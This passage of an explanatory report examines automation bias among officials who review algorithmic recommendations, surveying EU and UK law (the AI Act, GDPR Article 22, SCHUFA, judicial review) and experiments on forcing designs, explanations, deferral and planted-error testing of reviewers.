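| Recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags benefit claims for a person to check for fraud | High-risk |
| Decides who should get limited home-care hours first | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
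| Summarises an interview that the case handler attended and can check | Exempt |
| Sends an application to the right team | Outside the benefits category |

The Dutch childcare model would be high-risk under this approach, even though officials reviewed the claims it flagged. The Commission reasons that a flag can itself lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual pay by 26. An EU country could make the same argument about a tool like the Home Office's IPIC. A simple rule can do as much damage as a complicated model, so this exclusion seriously limits the Act's protection.

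The exemption for summaries is questionable too. It assumes that a case handler who was present can check the summary, but some of the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed spent only about two minutes doing so. Rickman found that a summary could omit a woman's illnesses without containing a false sentence. An exempt tool does not have to meet Article 14's design requirements, so its users may get less help with such omissions.

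The exemption also seems to conflict with a principle in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. Yet the Commission exempts the summaries partly because a human will check them. The two positions are compatible if the check only confirms that a summary has a minor role, but an office could too easily promise a check that its staff have no time to make.

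None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for Annex III uses, such as benefits, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Breast-screening software would normally fall under these product rules. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

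Systems already in use may have longer to comply. The Act generally covers an older system only if its design changes significantly. However, systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions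 must contain suitable safeguards.

A law that applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems easy to avoid. If a clerk clicks "approve" after the software has decided, the organisation can claim that a human made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it supplied the score but the lender made the decision.

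The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

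The judgment's reasoning could apply to many public decisions. Polish clerks kept more than 99% of the software's profiles, which looks very much like drawing strongly on them. But the case concerned a score passed from one organisation to another, and a court might treat differently a score that an agency produces for its own staff. The judgment also still allows governments to authorise such scores by law.

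Courts will need to be careful about treating agreement with software as evidence that a person deferred to it. As the Dane County trial showed, people may often reach the same answer without seeing the software's score. Withholding the score in a random sample of cases would better show how many decisions it changes.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone in many more situations, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

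In return, they must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

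The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, much of which predates the Act, explains the test in more detail. It says reviewers should weigh the recommendation against all the available information and any other relevant factors. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and they should not apply it routinely. The guidance also warns that automation bias can make human review meaningless. The Commissioner's office has been revising its guidance on automated decisions to reflect the new law.

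Under this test, whether a person's review of IPIC's recommendations is meaningful depends on what they read and how long they have, so seeing each recommendation is not enough.

The test can also work against the people it protects. Suppose a council uses software to refuse a woman a parking permit for disabled drivers. Under these provisions, she can demand that a person look at her case if the council admits that the software decided. She loses that right if the council says an officer was meaningfully involved, even if the officer spent ten seconds on the file. She could still complain that the review was a sham, but she would first have to find out how it was done.

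The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit took full effect, so it does not bind British courts, but they can take it into account. The "meaningful involvement" and "draws strongly" tests cover much the same thing, and a reviewer who follows nearly every score without reading the file should probably fail both.

### Taking an official to court

In England, people can also challenge a public body through judicial review, in which a court decides whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that several existing grounds for review could cover automation bias, although courts had not yet applied them to it. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, add improper delegation as another possible ground.

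| Ground | Example | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a relevant matter | An officer relies on a summary that omits a neighbour's disability | The law required the officer to consider it, and the officer did not |
| Inadequate inquiry | A benefits official accepts a fraud flag without opening the payslips | The official did not take reasonable steps to learn the facts |
| Fettering discretion | An officer follows every recommendation as a matter of course | The officer was not open to deciding otherwise |
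| Improper delegation | A supplier's software in effect makes the minister's decision | Someone without legal authority really made the decision |

An officer may also make a mistake by using a tool for something it was never designed to do, such as treating a score that predicts long-term unemployment as evidence of fraud. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that such a decision could rest on an irrelevant consideration or an error of fact.

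A planning case from 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, shows how fettering and delegation can overlap. The housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let a colleague make his decision. Much the same argument applies to an official whose policy is to refuse applications whenever software recommends it.

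An official may still rely heavily on advice, and ministers routinely follow their civil servants' recommendations. A policy of usually accepting the software's answer could be lawful if officers are willing to listen to someone who has a reason for an exception, but it is unlawful for them to refuse to consider that reason.

### Proving what the officer was thinking

How much a claimant has to prove about the officer's thinking depends on the legal ground for the challenge. In the invented planning case, the neighbour, Mrs Hale, wrote that her bedridden son would lose his only daylight. If she argues that the council ignored a relevant matter, she can point to the officer's report, which never mentions him, without having to prove that the officer trusted the software too much. Kazim and Tomlinson think such cases may be fairly simple, because a court can decide them without investigating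 automation bias.

She could still lose. She would have to show that the law required officials to consider her son's situation, rather than merely allowing them to. The council's duty to consider the effects on disabled people would help her. But the court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same, and the extension did pass the daylight test. She would also have to bring her claim within six weeks.

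Proving that the officer fettered their discretion would be much harder. The officer could honestly say that they read PlanAssist's draft and agreed with it. People are not always aware of their own automation bias, so the officer might sincerely deny it and still be wrong. Mrs Hale would have to use the circumstances to persuade the court that the officer had never seriously considered another answer.

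A high agreement rate would justify a closer look, but it could also mean that the system was right each time. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a triage system in which every case flagged as high-risk ends in an adverse decision. Evidence about the officer's own behaviour would be stronger, such as a log showing that they never opened Mrs Hale's letter, or an email from a manager telling staff to accept all recommendations by Friday.

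Claimants may have trouble obtaining such evidence. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that the government would have to collect detailed enough data on decisions and make it available, which it often does not do. The AI Act's logs could help claimants in the EU, but a deployer may be allowed to delete them after six months. Some Robodebt recipients were asked to account for income from years earlier.

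Zerilli and colleagues looked for legal concerns about automation bias in policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada. They found that such concerns had not been a major issue in any of the six countries, but they expected more litigation over public-sector algorithms. The lack of cases is poor evidence that officials exercise independent judgement, because someone who receives an ordinary refusal letter may never learn that software recommended the refusal.

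### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that these laws start from a mistaken assumption. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software. Others stress that officials may disagree with the software, or require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

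Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require. People defer to wrong advice, override good advice and can apply their own prejudices when they choose which advice to follow. He doubts that explanations or training would solve this, because explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

He also objects that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. If an agency can say that a human always makes the final decision, it has an answer to anyone who asks whether the tool is accurate or fair. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who failed to catch the error. In *Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score at sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The court relied on judges to compensate for problems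 they could not examine.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, Poland's labour ministry would have had to test whether clerks could recognise wrong profiles before it used profiles to deny people training.

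### Professionals with fair and discriminatory AI

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, supports part of Green's argument. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair, while others used a generic one that discriminated.

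The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

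Overriding many recommendations would not make oversight effective if reviewers overrode the wrong ones. Suppose an AI recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. If reviewers reverse the AI's decision for one in five of the 200 people at random, they choose 56 men and 44 women. They have overridden the AI 40 times, but the gap between men and women has fallen only from 20 to 12.

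The task was hard for individual reviewers because discrimination, like the gender bias in Gemma's summaries, is often visible only across many cases. A manager who sees one woman rejected may find a good reason for it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well reviewers catch more obvious errors, such as a missing criminal record or a wrong date of birth.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about public decisions. The participants worked in private companies, and no real applicant could phone them or appeal to a court. Officials have legal duties to treat people equally and may be more careful, as the Dutch civil servants seem to have been with the Moroccan surname. They may also have less time. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with officials and realistic caseloads to find out which matters more.

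### Replies to Green

The best evidence against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms comes from Allegheny County, where staff made up for many scores that were too low. Some of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied also did better than the algorithm. People can evidently correct errors when they have useful information that the software lacks. This weakens Green's general claim but supports his proposal, since an agency needs evidence to know whether its own staff have such information.

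A second reply is that officials do more than correct errors. A Dutch official with discretion could have spared a family from repaying its entire allowance over a missing €100, however accurate the risk model was. Correction rates do not measure this judgement, so a test based on them alone might lead an agency to remove a person it needs.

Defenders of oversight can also object that Green holds software to a higher standard than the system it replaces. Nobody tested whether Dutch grants officials were good at estimating a shopkeeper's income before giving them the job. If an agency has to wait years for evidence, people may suffer from slow or arbitrary human decisions in the meantime. This is a fair objection to an absolute ban on untested tools, but a randomised pilot can collect the evidence while some people benefit, as the Colorado pilot did.

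Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard than evidence. The Dutch parliament passed the strict benefits law, and Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after receiving misleading advice. A public vote helps only if the people voting know how the tool performs and what happens to the people it misjudges.

Zerilli and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the same problem, arguing that when software is much better than people at part of a task, the organisation should effectively bar staff from interfering with that part. This can reduce errors when the software is very accurate, because staff may introduce more mistakes than they correct. But an official who is legally required to exercise discretion cannot agree never to depart from the software. Parliament would have to change the law first, and someone would still need to handle the exceptions.

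The AI Act already goes a small way towards Green's proposal. Before first using most high-risk systems on the Annex III list, public bodies will have to assess the risks to fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for human oversight, but they will not have to show that those arrangements work. A benefits office could meet the requirement by writing that a trained official reviews every flag, without testing how many wrong flags its officials catch.

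## Designs that keep human judgement active

If an office tests its officials and finds that they miss many of the software's wrong flags, it could change what they see on the screen, which cases reach them, or how much time and authority they have to disagree. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the screen. Some of these changes help people catch wrong advice, but people often reject more good advice too, so overall accuracy may barely change.

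### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most human oversight works.

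Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers, nearly all new and all about generative AI. Both analyses express differences in units of standard deviation, so that they can combine studies that scored performance in different ways. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
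| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

People were more accurate with AI than without it, but on average the combination was less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without the software would see the improvement, but not that the software alone might have done better.

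The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, combining them with the AI improved on their performance alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

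| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works worst when inexperienced staff check software that is usually better than they are, though this may be the situation in which an office most wants oversight.

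*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would do better. The 2026 update found a loss again, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to a drafting tool like PlanAssist than to a risk score like Allegheny County's.

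A public body often cannot use only the better of the two. The law may require an official to decide, and an official can also make exceptions, an ability these experiments rarely measured. In practice, the body usually needs to work out how to help that official decide better.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people before they accept advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of these designs on 199 online workers. One made people record their own answer before they saw the AI's, another showed the advice only if they clicked for it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the software processed an image.

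Participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the pictures. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
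|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | could not arise | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, but only about 67% of the time with a forcing design. The forcing designs seem to have prevented some automation bias but also led people to override correct advice more often.

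The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). People who trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, so an office that chooses the design its staff like best may make them less careful.

Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did particularly badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs with people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Most of the differences in how often reviewers missed errors were not significant.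 *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that forcing designs made automation bias worse in some studies. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who can become so used to interruptions that they stop reading them.

Recording one's own judgement first also has a drawback when the advice is good. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and the others wrote down their own answer before seeing it.

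| | AI's opinion first | Doctor's own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who enjoyed using the tool | 96% | 98% |

Neither scores nor times differed significantly. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that matter most for treatment. When the analysis excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, those who gave their own answer first took significantly longer, by 92 seconds.

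The other group's own answers averaged 75% before they saw the AI's opinion, so reading it still helped them. They improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least 87%, so following it usually helped. The trial therefore measured the drawbacks of thinking first much better than how well it might protect against wrong advice. That protection could still justify an extra minute or two when an office is deciding whether to remove a child from home or stop a family's income.

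Doctors in the trial's second group pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. The tool was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that the answers influenced its analysis. If the tool repeats a doctor's mistake, it can make the doctor more confident in it. Software designers should fix this by having the tool produce its opinion before it receives the doctor's.

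Penda Health's tool comments only after the clinician has recorded a judgement, and radiologists in the Swedish trial first looked at each scan without the software's marks. Both workflows have had good results in real services, but neither trial tested the reverse order, so we don't know how much the order helped. Entering a view before seeing the software's can also become a formality if officers learn to type "approve" every time and then rely on the software's answer.

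### Explanations that make checking easier

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations, which are meant to help people catch errors, made no significant difference on average. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the effort of accepting it. They therefore have little reason to read an explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do.

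They tested this with mazes. An AI suggested which exit was correct and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people followed in small or medium-sized mazes, but it reduced the number in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker than finding a way through such a maze. When the researchers wrote out the route as a long list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

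A useful explanation for a benefits official would link a suspected overpayment to the relevant line on the payslip. Three paragraphs on how the model weighs income would take longer to read and give the official little to check.

However, the maze explanations always contained a visible mistake when the AI was wrong. Real explanations often don't, as with some of the sources that CORA, the dermatology tool, cited for its wrong answers.

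The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. But Vaccaro and colleagues report this only for the comparison with people working alone. The gain could come from people understanding the AI better, or from explanations persuading them to follow an AI that was usually right. The analysis was also exploratory, and studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

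Another possibility is to show people only part of the AI's solution. In one experiment reported in *AI Watchdog*, people who saw part of the solution relied less on wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

### Stated uncertainty and arguments for both sides

Software can also show a confidence level with its advice. In the meal experiment, some of the people who saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence level whenever the advice was uncertain, but this made no detectable difference. The 2024 meta-analysis found no overall benefit from showing confidence either.

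Confidence figures help only if they are accurate. Recommendations rated 80% certain should be right about 80% of the time. Even then, a person might reasonably check less when the figure is 99%, and so miss the rare mistake. A figure that is too high makes a bad recommendation more convincing.

A tool could instead present the best case for each outcome. In the invented planning example, a tool told to make the best case for refusal might have been more likely to mention Mrs Hale's disabled son. The officer would also have to choose between two arguments, which may take more thought than approving one.

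But reading arguments for and against takes longer, and the arguments can make a hopeless case seem plausible. If an extension plainly meets every rule, a fluent argument against it may lead an officer to refuse it wrongly. Both arguments can also miss the same fact, because the same tool wrote them from the same summary.

The tool in Everett's trial did something similar. It compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. But every group that used the tool saw the comparison, so the trial cannot show whether the comparison helped. An office could test two-sided advice by giving officers closed files with either one recommendation or two arguments, then counting the errors they catch and the good recommendations they reject.

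### Dividing cases between people and software

The designs so far give a person advice on every case. With deferral, the system decides or advises only where it is reliable, and passes the other cases to a person. An organisation could set this up as follows:

1. Collect past cases for which it knows the software's score, the person's decision and the right answer.
2. Group the cases by score, and compare how often the software and the person were right in each group.
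3. Let the software handle the groups where it did better, and give the rest to people.
4. Test the rule on new cases, and repeat the test whenever the software or the kind of case changes.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 benefit claims.

| | Number of claims | Software correct | Official correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is confident | 700 | 98% | 94% |
| Software is unsure | 300 | 70% | 85% |
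| All claims | 1,000 | 89.6% | 91.3% |

If the software handles the 700 claims and officials handle the other 300, together they get 94.1% right. That is more than either would get right alone, and nobody has to know when to override the software.

CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, learns when to use the AI's reading of a medical image and when to use the clinician's. It needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis, not the images themselves. In a simulation using past cases from British breast screening, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% compared with two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' work by 66%. The simulation cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were seeing only the cases the AI had referred to them.

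Agarwal and colleagues, in their 2023 working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to divide cases between people and AI instead of combining their judgements. They had radiologists read X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, although seeing the patient's history did.

In the study, radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction compared with their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though it and their own judgement were based largely on the same image.

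Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%. The AI also estimates 60%, based on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 60%. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence, together they would raise the chance to 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid such mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. This fits the finding that combinations of people and AI tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. However, the German and Swedish screening programmes found more cancers when radiologists worked with AI, so combining judgements can improve on ordinary practice, though it may do so by less than a good division of cases would.

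Another option is to divide a case into separate tasks. For example, software could search a site's planning history while an officer judges the effect on the neighbours. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the tasks in advance. On average, their results were slightly better than those of people or software alone, but far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results (p = 0.031), although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not prove the division caused them.

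Deferral removes one opportunity for automation bias by leaving some cases with no reviewer. If the software is confident and wrong, nobody catches the error. In the example, 14 of the 700 confident decisions are wrong, and somebody would have to check a random sample of the 700 to notice if that number rose. A benefits agency could limit the damage by letting software grant claims but never refuse them. The software would then make no wrongful refusals, although it would still make some overpayments.

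Officials who handle the remaining cases also have a harder job. An official might spend five minutes on a claim the system classifies with high confidence and 20 minutes on one it classifies with low confidence. If 70% of claims are high-confidence, automating them saves only 37% of the official's time. An agency that cut 70% of its staff would leave the others with far too little time for the difficult claims. Officials would also lose practice with ordinary cases, which help them recognise unusual ones.

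If the software gives advice on some cases but not others, the screen should show why there is no advice. Otherwise an official may take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well, when the software could not assess the case.

### Changing how the office works

Better screens help little if officials have no time to read them. The changes below are to the officials' job rather than the software.

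| Change | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time to read files | Fewer cases a day | Staff find faults in sound recommendations |
| Equal effort to accept or reject | Extra work on every acceptance | Staff paste in the same reason each time |
| Authority to depart from the advice | Less consistent decisions | Staff make exceptions mainly for people they like |
| Regular unaided work | Loss of the tool's help on those days | Staff save difficult cases for the days with the tool |
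| Random cases without the tool | Loss of the tool's help on those cases | The sample is too small to show anything |

The evidence for protected time is limited. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people under time pressure did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but when they did follow it, they seemed to move further towards the wrong answer. There were few cases of people following wrong advice, so the study could easily have missed an effect of time pressure on how often they did so.

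Checking everything may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, a sense that their work mattered and a chance to exchange views with colleagues.

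These were small workshops about people's experiences, and Faas and colleagues did not establish which approach catches the most errors. Staff who concentrate on borderline cases would miss mistakes the system makes with high confidence. An office could have staff closely read the borderline cases and a random few of the others.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people mentioned earlier, provides evidence on equal effort. Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

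The extra step needed to reject a figure made people miss more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was no worse, and by one measure slightly better (68% against 66%). If wrongly accepting a recommendation could stop somebody's income, an office should make rejecting it at least as easy as accepting it. If a wrong rejection is worse, requiring a short written reason for rejecting may be worth the effort.

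Paying people for accuracy did not help in this experiment. The bonus was 75 pence and went only to the most accurate tenth of participants, which may explain why it had no effect, unlike the larger rewards in the maze study. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them more careful with later ones either, so a brief demonstration of the software's mistakes may not be enough.

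Authority to depart from advice has to be usable in practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article on American public bodies, Spatola (2026) warns that deadlines and targets may lead officials to accept advice they have a formal right to reject. Officials also need managers who will act on repeated reports of the same fault, as staff at New Zealand's benefits ministry found.

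Wider authority to override recommendations can also allow prejudice to affect decisions, as it may have done among judges in Virginia. An office should therefore check who benefits from overrides as well as how many there are.

Regular unaided work mainly helps people maintain their skills. Doctors at a Japanese hospital kept theirs while alternating between aided and unaided colonoscopies. An office could do something similar, for example by turning off its drafting tool one day a week, provided it assigned that day's cases at random. Nobody has tested how much unaided work an official needs.

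Withholding the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases is mainly a way to measure how much it influences officials. If officials make the same decision as the software in 80% of cases where they can't see its recommendation, and in 92% of cases where they can, the recommendation has probably changed about 12% of decisions. This comparison doesn't show whether those changes were improvements.

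The sample has to be large enough. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% interval around that 12-point difference runs from about 9 to 15 points. With 50 in each, it runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the office could not be sure the recommendations had changed anything. If the tool is known to prevent serious harm, such as missed cancers, withholding it at random may be unethical, and a clinic should use closed cases instead.

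### Testing people with planted errors

An office can measure how much people follow advice by withholding it in random cases, but serious errors may be too rare to measure how well people catch them. Airports have the same difficulty with baggage screeners, who may work for years without seeing a bomb. Their X-ray software therefore inserts a false image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. It then tells the screener about the test, whether they reported the image or missed it, so they learn from mistakes without any danger to passengers.

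An office could similarly attach wrong recommendations to files where it knows the right answer. Suppose officers catch 120 of 200 planted errors. Their correction rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 53% to 67%.

This calculation treats the 200 results as independent. If ten officers each saw 20 errors, and some officers were much better than others, the true uncertainty would be larger. Individual results are also imprecise. An officer who catches six errors out of ten could have a true correction rate between about 31% and 83%, so a manager should not rank staff on such results.

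The office also needs to know how often officers reject good advice. Suppose they wrongly reject 40 of 800 correct recommendations, or 5%. Their correction rate is then 12 times their harmful override rate. By the joint-accuracy formula, their review makes decisions more accurate than the software alone if the software is right less than about 92% of the time.

How often people catch an error depends heavily on its type. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An office that planted only wrong dates would therefore overestimate how well its officers catch errors in general. Of the 200 planted errors, officers might catch 90 of 100 false statements but only 30 of 100 omissions,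 and the overall rate of 60% would not show this difference.

Frequent tests can also make people more careful than usual. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, published in 2005, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a tenth of the recommendations in a test are wrong and real errors are much rarer, the test may exaggerate the share of real errors that officers catch. Planting errors less often is more realistic, but collecting 200 results then takes much longer.

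Closed files are the safest place to start testing whether officers catch planted errors, because a mistake cannot affect anyone. But officers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they normally would. Planting errors in live work better shows how carefully they usually read, but it needs strict safeguards because a missed error could affect a real person.

If a council plants a wrong recommendation to refuse a disabled parking permit to test an officer, the system should hold the officer's decision until it has revealed the error and restored the original recommendation. The officer must then decide again before any letter goes out. The council should keep the test out of the applicant's permanent record and make sure nobody asks the applicant for extra documents because of it.

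Tests that use planted errors should exclude some live cases. A planted error in an urgent child-protection call could delay a visit, and one on a breast scan could distract a radiologist from a real cancer. Archived calls and scans are better for these tests, even if they are less realistic.

Staff should know that the office uses planted errors, though not which cases contain them. Otherwise they may feel tricked, especially if the results affect their careers. Even when they are told, some may start looking for tests and rejecting good advice, or dismiss a real fault as another test. At 15 minutes each, 200 tests also take 50 hours of staff time.

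### Publishing the results

An agency could publish correction rates from a trial before it adopts a tool, as Green's proposal would require, and again after staff have used the tool for some time. Spatola reports that in his own research, people who came to rely on direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors, so a good result in the first month may not last.

Asking staff how much they trust the software is a poor way to tell whether they will reject its mistakes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

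Agencies should publish the number and type of planted errors, the time officers had for each file, and both the correction rate and the harmful override rate. Publishing only the correction rate gives managers a reason to raise it even if officers reject more correct recommendations. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Under pressure, officers raise their correction rate from 60% to 80%, but their harmful override rate also rises, from 5% to 12%. They catch 20 more errors but wrongly override 63 more correct recommendations, so the share of correct decisions falls from 91.5% to 87.2%.
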